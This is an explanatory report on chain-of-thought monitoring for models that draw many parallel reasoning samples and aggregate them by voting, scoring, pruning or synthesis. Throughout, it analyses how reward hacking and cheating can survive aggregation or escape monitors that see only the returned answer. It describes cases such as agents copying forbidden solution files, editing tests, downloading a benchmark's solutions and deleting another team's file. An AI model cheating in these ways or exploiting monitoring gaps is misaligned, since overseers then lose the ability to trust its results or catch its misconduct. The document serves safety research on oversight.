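# Monitoring AI models that draw many parallel reasoning samples and discard most of them

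## How many reasoning samples become one answer

Parallel sampling runs a language model several times on the same question to get a better answer. Each run produces a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), which is the text the model writes while working towards an answer, and then the answer itself. A step called aggregation then produces a single answer from these runs, and the person who asked never sees most of the text. Safety researchers value traces because they can show signs of misbehaviour, so it matters whether those signs can appear only in the discarded text. No published experiment seems to have measured how often that happens, so any answer has to draw on related evidence, beginning with how these systems work.

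### One question, 33 runs

Suppose a haulage firm asks a model for the smallest number of lorries that can carry a list of loads, and the system runs the model 33 times. Nineteen runs give 12 lorries, nine give 13 and five give 11, so the system returns 12, the most common answer.

The user, a dispatcher, sees the number 12 and perhaps a sentence of explanation. The developer who built the dispatching software may see more, depending on where the model runs. If the firm runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own machines, the developer has all 33 traces and can store or delete them. A developer who uses a commercial provider sees less. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning, according to the GPT-5.5 edition of its developer guide, *Reasoning models*. Developers can request a summary and see the number of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words), which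 OpenAI bills as output. xAI's *Multi Agent* documentation, updated in November 2026, describes a service in which 4 or 16 agents work on a query together, so their traces are not independent samples. The customer gets the leading agent's tool calls and final response. xAI returns the other agents' reasoning only on request and in encrypted form, though the customer pays for those tokens too.

A monitor is a person, model or classifier that reads traces or actions and flags suspected misbehaviour. What it can read depends on how the provider has set up the system. A provider that generates 33 traces could pass the monitor all of them before deleting any, only the 19 that agreed with the result, or only the result. If it passes on only the result, the monitor has no more information than the dispatcher.

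The runs differ because the software picks each token partly by chance. The model computes a score for each possible next token, and the software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, written $T$, controls how likely the software is to draw lower-scoring tokens. A token with score $z$ gets a probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$, so if one token is twice as likely as another at $T = 1$, it is four times as likely at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding. Each drawn token affects the scores that follow, so a small early difference, such as loading the heaviest crate first instead of the bulkiest, can lead to a different plan and a different total.

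### Counting votes

The rule in the lorry example is majority voting, which returns the answer that the largest number of samples reached. For language models it goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, a Google Research paper that named the method self-consistency. The procedure has three steps. They first prompted the model with worked examples, so that it would write out its reasoning before answering. Then, instead of taking the single greedy output, they sampled 40 outputs per question at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, with three of their four models drawing only from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step. Finally a short program extracted the answers (in arithmetic, the first number after the words "The answer is") and returned the most frequent one. With $m$ samples and answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the returned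 answer is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For the lorries the three sums are 19, 9 and 5.

The method rests on the hypothesis that many different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same right answer, while faulty ones are less likely to agree with each other. The runs don't need to communicate, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, lists the lack of interaction between them as one of the method's defining properties.

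The formula does not include the content of the reasoning traces, which matters for monitoring. Wang, Wei and colleagues write $r_i$ for the trace that leads to answer $a_i$, and treat it as a hidden variable to sum over and drop. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the whole output, averaged per token so that long outputs were not penalized. In that version, the trace affects the vote only through this probability. The weights were so similar that a plain count did about as well.

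Under majority voting, the system discards the reasoning behind the winning answer as well as the reasoning behind the losing ones. A discarded trace is one whose text the system does not show with the returned answer, so all 33 lorry traces are discarded. A minority trace is one that reached a different answer from the one returned, and 14 of the 33 are minority traces. The software could show one of the 19 agreeing traces as an explanation, but the choice would be arbitrary and the other 18 would remain hidden.

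Voting also requires answers that can match. The original form of self-consistency works only when the possible answers form a fixed set. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) notes that even then, exact matching fails when answers differ slightly in wording. In open-ended work, valid outputs rarely repeat, so if a model drafted a contract 33 times, most drafts would get one vote each. *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* (2025) calls voting ill-defined for such work.

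### Scoring and rewriting

Best-of-N selection avoids the matching problem. A separate scorer gives each of the N samples a numerical score, and the system returns the sample with the highest score, $i^* = \arg\max_i R(x, y_i)$, where $x$ is the question, $y_i$ the $i$-th output and $R$ the scorer. The scorer is often a reward model, a model trained to predict how good an output is. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) lists a similar method, Universal Self-Consistency, in which the model itself inspects all the sampled answers and picks the most consistent one.

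*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats majority voting as a special case of best-of-N in which agreement among samples serves as the reward. The comparison is a little loose, because a sample's score under voting depends on the other samples, while a reward model can score a sample on its own. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a hybrid, weighted voting guided by reward models or checking programs, and warns that majority-based rules can overlook a correct answer that few samples reach.

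If a reward model scores one of the five runs that answered 11 highest, the dispatcher gets 11. The minority traces now number 28, far more than half, because "minority" here means any trace that disagrees with the returned answer, however many there are. The change also helps an overseer in one respect, because the returned answer comes from a single trace that a person can read, whereas an answer chosen by majority vote has no single source.

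In synthesis, a model reads several traces or answers and writes a new answer from them. *HEAVYSKILL* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a two-stage version called heavy thinking. In the first stage, the model works on the problem in 8 or 16 independent runs at temperature 1.0. The software then combines the traces into one long prompt. It shortens them because complete traces would exceed the model's maximum input length, and it shuffles them so that the model does not favour a trace because of its position.

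In the second stage a model, by default the same one, is prompted to summarise the attempts in the bundle, analyse where they differ and judge which is correct. The prompt includes a warning that the right answer "may come from very few thinkers", or from none of them, in which case the model should think the problem through again. An optional loop feeds the resulting summary back in and repeats the stage. Wang, Guo and colleagues also packaged the procedure as a plain-text instruction file for coding agents, and that file restricts the output to the final answer, without the comparison that produced it.

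Synthesis therefore creates an extra trace. In the lorry example, this would be the 34th, in which the model weighed the other 33, and the instruction file's output rule would keep it hidden too. Reading it could be valuable because it might include a comment on something odd in one of the attempts, though the software might have cut the odd passage before the model received it. Because the model may reason afresh, the returned answer can differ from all 33 samples, which would make them all minority traces.

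Some newer designs merge the runs through the model's internal computation instead of through text. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) passes on the branches' internal states instead of their written traces. The method in *Think in Parallel, Answer as One* averages the next-token scores from the different traces as it writes each token of the answer. An overseer can still read the traces behind such an average, but no written reasoning shows how they were combined into the answer.

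### Branches that never finish

Generating dozens of complete traces takes dozens of times as much compute as generating one, so engineers have a reason to stop the unpromising ones early. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (Bi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. The system starts $N$ traces and pauses each at a set length. It scores every fragment between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to lead to a correct answer, completes the $k$ best, and takes the vote among those alone. In the paper's standard test, $N$ is 64, the pause comes at 2,048 tokens and $k$ is 8, so 56 of the 64 traces are never finished. The score can come from outside the model, through a similarity rule or a second model that reads the text, or from inside, through the model's own confidence or a small trained module that reads its internal state. In every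 version the score estimates correctness, so a fragment that contains a plan to cheat does not score lower for that reason.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-Probe*, prune by agreement. At fixed intervals (every 500 tokens in the data they collected) the software interrupts each branch, appends a marker that ends the thinking phase together with the words "The final answer is", and records what the model writes next. Let $A_{i,t}$ be the answer of branch $i$ at probe $t$, and $d_t$ the most common answer across all branches at that probe. The system stops branch $i$ if

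$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \mathbf{1}(A_{i,t-j} \neq d_{t-j}) \geq k$$

The sum has $k$ terms, so it reaches $k$ only when the branch has disagreed with the majority at each of the last $k$ probes. A single agreement among them keeps the branch running for now. A separate rule halts all the branches when the majority answer has stayed the same for $u$ probes in a row. Neither rule applies during a warm-up period, because early majorities are unstable. The tests used values of $k$ between 8 and 12. With $k = 10$, a branch that keeps disagreeing generates 4,500 tokens between its first disagreeing probe and its last.

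The design follows from Zheng and colleagues' observation that the winning answer first took the lead, on average, 31 per cent of the way along the longest branch. Judged by accuracy per token, much of the reasoning after that point was probably wasted.

On the lorry question, Parallel-Probe would cut off the branches that persisted with 13 or 11 and, when the majority settled, often many of those heading for 12 as well. Other methods target agreeing traces directly. *DeepPrune* (2025) groups traces that a judge model predicts will reach the same answer and lets at most 20 from the largest group finish. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) describes a different approach called Adaptive Consistency, which draws samples one after another and stops once the running vote looks settled, so the remaining traces are never generated.

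The absence of a warning sign is weaker evidence in a trace that stopped a third of the way through than in a complete one. An unfinished trace's last recorded answer may also mislead. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) found that, in single traces, the answer can stay the same through repeated probing and still change later, so a branch that Parallel-Probe counts as agreeing or disagreeing with the majority might have switched if it had continued.

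### Disagreement, improper routes and warning signs

Disagreeing with the majority and misbehaving are different properties, and a trace can easily have one without the other. A lorry trace that answers 13 may contain nothing worse than an addition error. It is a minority trace only because of its answer, which could even be the right one.

One of the nineteen traces that answered 12 might not have planned the loads at all. The model might instead have opened a file containing last week's solution, which it had been told to leave alone, and copied the number. The vote would count that trace the same as the eighteen that did the work, and an auditor who reads only minority traces would miss it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems in which a program can check each step, and found correct answers at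 the end of invalid derivations. An invalid derivation is not misconduct, but the finding shows that a correct answer does not prove the model reached it properly. An auditor can't rely on the explanation that accompanies the answer either. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) documents cases where a model acknowledges the influence of a misleading hint in its thinking text but omits it from the visible answer.

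A trace can also contain a warning sign but end in good behaviour. In one run, the model might write that it could report 12 without verifying it because nobody will check the total, and then verify it anyway. The answer is right and the model has done nothing wrong, but an overseer would still want to see the passage, because another run might skip the verification. The passage is therefore evidence about the per-trace rate, $p$, the probability that one sampled trace misbehaves on a given question. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), makes a similar point, that traces can give early insight into a model's goals "even if the model takes no misaligned actions".

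A single trace can contain a minority answer, cheating and an explicit mention of that cheating. The distinctions still matter because majority voting filters traces only by their answers. It can keep a bad trace from deciding the result if the misbehaviour changed that trace's answer. If the answer stayed the same, voting can't filter out the misbehaviour, and the effect on the odds of rare misbehaviour depends on $p$ and on how the runs are correlated.

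### Why anyone reads the traces

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) defines chain-of-thought monitoring as one language model inspecting another's reasoning and flagging what it finds. The system can then block the output, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review. This assumes that the reasoning contains something worth finding, and Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to think it does.

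One reason is that models have to write some of their reasoning down. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, the computation for each token runs upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, and the more serious harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably require long chains. The other reason is that models often write their intentions down even when they don't need to, sometimes in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". Developers who reward only the final answer put no direct pressure on the trace to look respectable, so it can include things that the output would conceal.

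Neither reason is secure. Korbak and colleagues describe four ways in which the opportunity could close:

- heavier training on outcomes alone may let the writing drift away from legible English;
- developers may start to train the trace itself, for brevity or good manners, which could make it a less faithful account;
- pressure on the answer can leak into the trace, since the same parameters often produce both;
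- new architectures may carry out long reasoning in internal states and write none of it down.

Even without these changes, a reasoning trace that shows no misconduct is weak evidence that the model behaved well when the task does not force it to reason in text. A model that learns it is being monitored might also start leaving things out on purpose.

Publishing every trace could backfire, because readers would object to ugly passages and developers would then feel pressure to train the traces to look safe. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend for or against it. Their concern gives a provider a decent reason to withhold the lorry traces from the dispatcher, but hardly a reason to withhold them from its own monitor.

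Their argument concerns a model with one trace and the action that follows from it. Extending it to parallel sampling is an inference, and only part of it carries over. Each of the 33 runs has to write down its own long reasoning, so the point about necessity holds for each run, but the vote is a few lines of ordinary code and leaves no reasoning to read. The text that helps explain why the dispatcher got 12 is spread over 19 traces, and all 33 are relevant to what the model might do next time. Reading every trace takes computing time and also raises the risk of a false alarm. Every monitor has a false alarm rate, $f$, the probability that it flags a harmless trace. If an overseer treats an answer as suspect whenever the monitor flags at least one of the traces behind it (the any-flag rule), that error has 33 chances to occur.

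## What probability theory says about aggregation and rare misbehaviour

Repeated sampling makes both false alarms and actual misbehaviour more likely. If a system runs a model dozens of times per question, a model that rarely misbehaves in a single run will fairly often misbehave in at least one run. Whether the user receives that run's output depends mostly on the aggregation rule.

### At least one bad trace

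Take a single question with per-trace rate $p$, and suppose the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the others. This is reasonable when the runs start from the same prompt and share nothing afterwards, because the software makes its random draws separately in each. One trace is free of misbehaviour with probability $1-p$ and all $N$ are free of it with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

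$$P(\text{at least one misbehaves}) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

With $N = 33$ and $p$ = 1 per cent, the chance of at least one misbehaving trace is $1 - 0.99^{33}$, or about 28 per cent. It passes one half at $N = 69$. Multiplying $N$ by $p$ gives a quick estimate of 33 per cent, which is too high because it counts a question with two bad traces twice.

### When misbehaviour wins the vote

For majority voting, start with a simple case in which every misbehaving trace reaches the same wrong answer and every other trace reaches the right one. The wrong answer then wins if at least 17 of the 33 traces misbehave. A particular set of $k$ traces misbehaves, and the rest do not, with probability $p^k(1-p)^{33-k}$. There are $\binom{33}{k}$ such sets, so

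$$P(\text{misbehaviour wins}) = \sum_{k=17}^{33}\binom{33}{k}p^k(1-p)^{33-k}$$

At $p$ = 1 per cent the sum is about $10^{-25}$, which is effectively zero. At least one trace misbehaves on 28 per cent of questions, but the vote almost never returns that trace's answer. An overseer who read only the returned answer and the traces that agreed with it would find nothing wrong, because the misbehaving traces are all in the minority.

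The simple case assumes that all the misbehaving traces agree, which makes misbehaviour more likely to win the vote, and that all the honest traces agree, which makes it less likely. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide, which bears on the first assumption. The second fails on questions where honest answers differ. If they vary so much that three matching votes are enough to win, a 1 per cent rate of misbehaviour gives it a small but no longer negligible chance of winning, 0.4 per cent.

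### The same average with a different spread

The binomial sum rises steeply around $p = 1/2$. Voting is less likely than a single run to return the misbehaving answer when $p$ is below one half, and more likely when $p$ is above it. Condorcet described this pattern for juries in 1785. At $p$ = 60 per cent, a vote among 33 traces returns the misbehaving answer about 88 per cent of the time.

A model might misbehave often on a few questions and still look well behaved on average. If it misbehaves 60 per cent of the time on one question in 60 and never on the others, its average rate is 1 per cent. A model that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time on every question has the same average rate, but aggregation affects the two models very differently.

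| With 33 traces per question | 1% on every question | 60% on one question in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Average per-trace rate | 1% | 1% |
| Questions with at least one misbehaving trace | 28% | 1.7% |
| Questions where the vote returns misbehaviour | about 0% | 1.5% |

An evaluator has to repeat the same questions to tell these models apart, because running each question once would give a rate of about 1 per cent for both. Which traces an auditor should read also depends on the model. In the right-hand column, when the selected answer is a misbehaving one, the minority traces are the honest ones, and an auditor who read only those would see a well-behaved model.

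A strict majority vote can't quite double the average rate of misbehaviour, $\bar{p}$, whatever the spread or the dependence between traces. Misbehaviour needs at least 17 of the 33 votes to win a question, and questions have an average of only $33\bar{p}$ misbehaving traces. By Markov's inequality, the share of questions it wins is therefore at most $33\bar{p}/17$, or about $1.94\bar{p}$. If three votes are enough to win, the limit rises to $11\bar{p}$.

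There is little direct evidence on how misbehaviour is spread across questions, but there is some on how correct answers are. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem on two sets of mathematics problems and found that the correct answer appeared only rarely on many of them. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) studied 198 hard science questions and found that a 64-sample vote raised one small model's average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent but lowered its accuracy on 56.6 per cent of the questions. Cheating probably varies at least as much from question to question, since a run can copy from an answer file only where there is one.

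### Choosing by score

Best-of-N has a weaker guarantee than voting. It returns one of the sampled traces unchanged, so if the returned trace misbehaves, at least one of the $N$ traces misbehaved. Write $M_i$ for the event that trace $i$ misbehaves. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

$$P(\text{returned trace misbehaves}) \leq P(M_1 \cup \dots \cup M_N) \leq \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(M_i) = Np$$

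The proof does not assume that the traces are independent, and it assumes nothing about the scorer. If the traces are independent, the middle term equals $1-(1-p)^N$. A scorer that ranks every misbehaving trace above every honest one returns misbehaviour with exactly this probability, because it does so whenever the batch contains any. For the 33 traces at 1 per cent, this is 28 per cent. A scorer whose scores are unrelated to misbehaviour returns it 1 per cent of the time, the same as a single run. One that always ranks misbehaviour last returns it only if all 33 traces misbehave, which has probability $10^{-66}$.

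Real scorers fall somewhere in between, and Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use an identity that covers those cases too. Let $u$ be a trace's rank, meaning the share of the model's possible traces on that question that score lower. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the highest of $N$ ranks is below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so the winner's rank has density $Nu^{N-1}$. Gui and colleagues combine this density with the average quality at each rank. Replacing quality with $m(u)$, the probability that a trace at rank $u$ misbehaves, gives

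$$P(\text{returned trace misbehaves}) = \int_0^1 m(u)\,Nu^{N-1}\,du$$

The density never exceeds $N$ and $m(u)$ averages to $p$, which gives a second proof of the bound $Np$. The formula also shows how quickly the risk grows as misbehaving traces move up the ranking.

| Where the misbehaving 1% of traces rank | Chance that best-of-33 returns one |
|---|---|
| In the bottom 1% of scores | about 0% |
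| Evenly throughout | 1% |
| Evenly within the top half | 2% |
| Evenly within the top tenth | 9.7% |
| In the top 1% of scores | 28% |

A scorer that slightly favours misbehaviour therefore does limited damage. Most of the danger comes from the top of the ranking, which ordinary evaluations of reward models barely measure because they average over all the scores. Gui and colleagues point out that at $N = 64$ about half of the winners come from the top 1 per cent. They also prove that if two scorers differ only in the top fraction $\delta$ of ranks, the average quality of what they return differs by at most $1-(1-\delta)^N$ times the range of possible quality. A fault confined to the top 1 per cent can thus affect 8 per cent of choices at $N = 8$ and 28 per cent at $N = 33$, so a developer who tests with eight samples and deploys with 33 learns rather little about the fault from testing.

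Some systems score first and vote afterwards. In the pruning test described earlier, Bi and colleagues kept 8 of 64 fragments for the vote. If the pruning score favoured misbehaviour, five bad traces among the 64 could form a majority of the eight survivors. At a 1 per cent rate of misbehaviour, this would happen on about one question in 2,100, whereas a vote among all 64 would practically never return misbehaviour.

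### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task, is the realistic case in which a scorer ranks misbehaviour highest, because a successful hack gets a high score by definition. If a programming task uses tests as its scorer, a run that edits the tests so that they always pass gets full marks.

Researchers use the term both for cheating of this sort within a run and for a related statistical effect of selection, in which the winning score keeps rising as $N$ grows while the true quality of the winner falls. The statistical effect can occur without any trace that a monitor would call misbehaviour, since the winner may just be a poor answer that was scored too highly. It matters here because it shows how selection favours answers that the scorer overrates by mistake.

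Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the statistical effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item most. They sampled 60,000 responses to one prompt from a small model and built a scorer that was accurate except at the top, where quality fell as the score rose. As the number of samples increased, the true quality of the selected response rose and then fell. The same pattern appeared in some runs with small reward models trained on preference data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong.

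Their main theorem is that, under certain conditions on the selection method, true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses direction exactly once. This allows four patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline. Gui and colleagues are more careful about when a single reversal is guaranteed. They prove that the curve of quality against $N$ can't have more turning points than the curve of quality against score rank, so a single reversal depends on the scorer's fault being simple enough.

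How the scorer's errors are distributed also matters. When a score is the true quality plus an independent error, Gui and colleagues show that:

- with Gaussian errors, larger $N$ keeps improving the result;
- with Laplace errors, in which large mistakes are more common, the improvement levels off;
- with heavy-tailed errors, in which huge mistakes are more common still, quality eventually drops back to that of a random sample.

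These results assume that errors are equally large for good and bad answers. If bad answers have more variable scores, even Gaussian errors can make selection worse than picking at random. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar result by comparing the highest score among correct answers with the highest among incorrect ones. Cheating could plausibly produce such variable scores, with most attempts failing outright and a few getting a perfect score, but neither paper measured cheating.

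Pass-or-fail checks allow a simpler calculation. Suppose a run passes honestly with probability $a$ and passes by cheating with probability $b$, and the system keeps sampling until something passes. The returned run is a cheat with probability

$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

and the number of attempts does not enter into it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the corresponding point about wrong programs that pass incomplete tests: more sampling can't reduce the false-positive rate, which puts a ceiling on accuracy however much computing power the system uses.

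*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives figures for $a$ and $b$ from a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, 41.5 per cent of runs passed, but only 26.1 per cent passed honestly, so 15.4 per cent passed by cheating, for example by finding a published solution. Keeping only the runs that pass raises the share that involve cheating from 15 to 37 per cent. These figures are averages over models and tasks. On a task that a model never solves honestly, $a$ is zero and every passing run involves cheating.

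Evidence on whether selection makes cheating worse in practice is mixed. On real sets of candidate answers, Gui and colleagues found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare and all occurred in code generation. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) looked for cheating directly. At each turn of a terminal task, one model proposed four or eight actions and a second model picked the one to execute. Another model that could see the tests and reference solutions then judged the 2,300 attempts that passed. It labelled 0.9 per cent of the passing attempts made without selection as reward hacking, compared with 0.7 per cent of those made with selection, and no setting differed significantly from its baseline.

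That is close to what a selector indifferent to cheating would produce. Its instructions were to look for genuine progress, which may have helped. On one retrieval task, however, the selector picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's online repository, reasoning that the source code there probably defined the expected answer. It then kept choosing actions that downloaded the repository and read the solution. The counts cover only cheating that an agent carried out in an attempt that passed, so they do not show how often rejected actions proposed shortcuts. A monitor that reads only the executed actions would miss those proposals.

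Several methods deliberately weaken selection. Soft best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues tuned to limit the damage, picks trace $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random and the risk is $p$. As $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. The bound $Np$ still applies, because the method returns one of the sampled traces. In the experiment with a fault in the top 5 per cent of scores, a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with around 50 or more samples. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found only a modest benefit in robot-control models with 75 candidates, because no single setting worked best for both safety and task performance under every type of scoring error. *From Curiosity to Caution*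 (2026) proposes a more pessimistic selection rule and reports that quality keeps improving with $N$, whereas quality under standard best-of-N rises and then falls.

### Why synthesis has no such bound

The proof for best-of-N depends on the returned text being one of the samples. Wahi (2026) likewise notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-N can return only what the base model sampled, so finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces it and how many samples the system draws. A synthesising model writes new text, which can contain misbehaviour even when none of the samples did.

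Let $s_0$ be the probability that the synthesised answer misbehaves when all $N$ traces are clean, and $s_1$ the probability when at least one is not. Then

$$P(\text{synthesised answer misbehaves}) = s_0(1-p)^N + s_1\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]$$

If $p$ is zero, this equals $s_0$, which could be anything between 0 and 1, so no formula in $N$ and $p$ alone can bound it. In the lorry example, one trace might contain the location of last week's solution and a decision not to open it, while another contains a complaint that the loads are impossible to plan from scratch. Neither trace contains misbehaviour, but a model that reads both and has access to the files might combine them and copy the old answer.

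Synthesis can also be safer than selection, since the model may notice a bad trace and ignore it, which would make $s_1$ small. Both $s_1$ and $s_0$ need to be measured for each system. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied networks of 256 agents and found that 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. If a synthesising model reacted to a bad trace in its prompt as those agents reacted to a cheating neighbour, $s_1$ would be 0.44 and $s_0$ would be 0.02. With 33 traces, each with a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving, about 14 per cent of the synthesised answers would misbehave. The comparison is loose, because Vaid's agents were doing their own tasks and had not been asked to compare attempts and find the flaws.

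### What a vote can't remove

The calculation for voting assumed that misbehaviour changes the answer. A run like the one that copied last week's lorry total votes with the majority instead. Suppose cheating traces always reach the winning answer and honest ones reach it with probability $h$. The expected share of cheats among the winning votes is then roughly

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)h}$$

which is greater than $p$ whenever $h$ is below 1. With $p$ at 1 per cent and $h$ at 58 per cent, about the share that agreed in the lorry example, the result is 1.7 per cent. On a harder question, where a tenth of the runs copy the right answer and a quarter of the honest runs find it, 31 per cent of the votes for it come from copying. A system that shows the user one of the agreeing traces as an explanation would show a copied one with the same probability.

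This may become more of a problem as models improve. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found that models took shortcuts on frontier science and mathematics benchmarks at rates from 16 per cent on one to 42 per cent on another. Weaker models took shortcuts more often when they could not solve a problem cleanly, but stronger models' shortcuts more often led to an answer that counted as correct. Voting would therefore discard many of the shortcuts taken by weaker models and keep more of those taken by stronger ones.

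Aggregation also cannot prevent harm that happens during a run. If each run can use tools on a live system, a run may delete a file or send a message before the system counts any votes. The risk of such harm is $1-(1-p)^N$ whichever rule produces the final answer, so if $p$ is 1 per cent, going from one run to 33 raises the risk from 1 per cent to 28 per cent. Giving each run its own isolated copy of the environment avoids this. Bhandari and colleagues chose between actions before carrying any out, which at least prevents harm from the actions that the selector rejects.

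### When the traces are not independent

Runs on a given question are independent if their random draws are separate, but across a mixed set of questions, runs that share a question are still correlated. In the example where one question in 60 has a rate of 60 per cent, a randomly chosen trace has a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving. Once one trace has misbehaved, the next trace on the same question has a 60 per cent chance of doing so, because only the questions with the 60 per cent rate produce misbehaviour.

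Runs on the same question become dependent if they share something that varies, such as a search result, a scratch folder or the opening stretch of a trace from which several branches continue. A simple model captures the effect. With probability $c$, the shared item settles the matter for every run, so either all of them misbehave (with probability $p$) or none do. Otherwise the runs are independent. Each trace still misbehaves with probability $p$, and the correlation between any two traces is exactly $c$. The chance of at least one misbehaving trace becomes

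$$cp+(1-c)\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]$$

and the chance that misbehaviour wins the vote becomes $cp$ plus $1-c$ times the earlier binomial sum. For 33 traces at 1 per cent:

| | $c = 0$ | $c = 0.2$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one trace misbehaves | 28% | 23% | 1% |
| Best-of-33, scorer prefers misbehaviour | 28% | 23% | 1% |
| Best-of-33, scorer indifferent | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Best-of-33, scorer avoids misbehaviour | about 0% | 0.2% | 1% |
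| Majority vote returns misbehaviour | about 0% | 0.2% | 1% |

Correlation between traces brings every rule's result closer to that of a single run. It reduces the worst case for best-of-N, but it also removes much of the protection that voting gives against rare misbehaviour. The vote's chance of returning rare misbehaviour rises from $10^{-25}$ to 0.2 per cent, almost entirely because of batches in which all 33 traces misbehave together. On the question with a 60 per cent rate, the same amount of correlation lowers that chance from 88 to 82 per cent. A synthesising model would receive bad traces on fewer questions (23 per cent instead of 28), though on some of them every trace in its prompt would be bad.

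The model keeps $p$ fixed, which is probably too optimistic when runs can read each other's work. In Vaid's experiments, seeing a teammate's cheat made agents more likely to cheat, so sharing a record raised the rate of cheating as well as the correlation between agents.

### Measured cheating rates in the formulas

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety firm launched in December 2026, measures how often each model's agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the launch. The test counts several kinds of conduct as cheating. In one example, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was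 still using, and a later vote can't undo that kind of harm.

The table shows what 33 independent runs would do if a model's average rate applied equally to every task.

| Model | Average cheating rate | At least one of 33 runs cheats | Most of the 33 runs cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 23% | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 75% | about 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | almost 100% | 93% |

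Even the best model in the ranking would therefore produce a cheating run on almost a quarter of tasks. A selector that preferred cheating would return a cheating run on each of those tasks. The last column applies only to tasks where answers from different runs can match, which is not the case for many agent tasks.

These rates are averages over scenarios, however, and the table shows only what would happen if every scenario had the same rate. If all of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating came from one of the 25 scenarios, its rate there would be 20 per cent. At least one of 33 runs would almost certainly cheat in that scenario and none would in the other 24, so the average chance of at least one run cheating would be 4 per cent instead of 23. A majority would still almost never cheat. If Gemini 3.8 Flash always cheated in some scenarios and never in the rest, voting would return cheating 63 per cent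 of the time instead of 93, the same as a single run.

The averages are also uncertain. Faisal's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Over 33 runs, the chance of at least one cheating run would be 33 per cent at the lower end and 93 per cent at the upper end.

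## Experiments on majority voting and minority answers

Most experiments on majority voting measure wrong answers, and none of those described here measures deliberate misbehaviour. A model that gets a chemistry question wrong has usually just made a mistake, and its trace may contain nothing that would worry an overseer. The results still matter for monitoring because voting compares only the answers, so it treats a wrong answer the same way whether it came from confusion or cheating. The experiments can therefore show when voting removes a bad answer and when it makes that answer more likely to win, but not how often models cheat or whether cheating traces agree with each other as often as mistaken ones do.

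### Questions that voting makes worse

Bahuguna found that majority voting lowered accuracy on most questions for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B, which the previous section discussed, and Llama-3-8B. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark with four options per question. Voting lowered Llama's accuracy on 65.7 per cent of them, although it raised the model's average accuracy from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent. Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions, then registered a prediction that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of questions before testing it on the other 151. Voting lowered accuracy on 60.3 per cent of those 151 questions for Qwen and 65.6 per cent for Llama.

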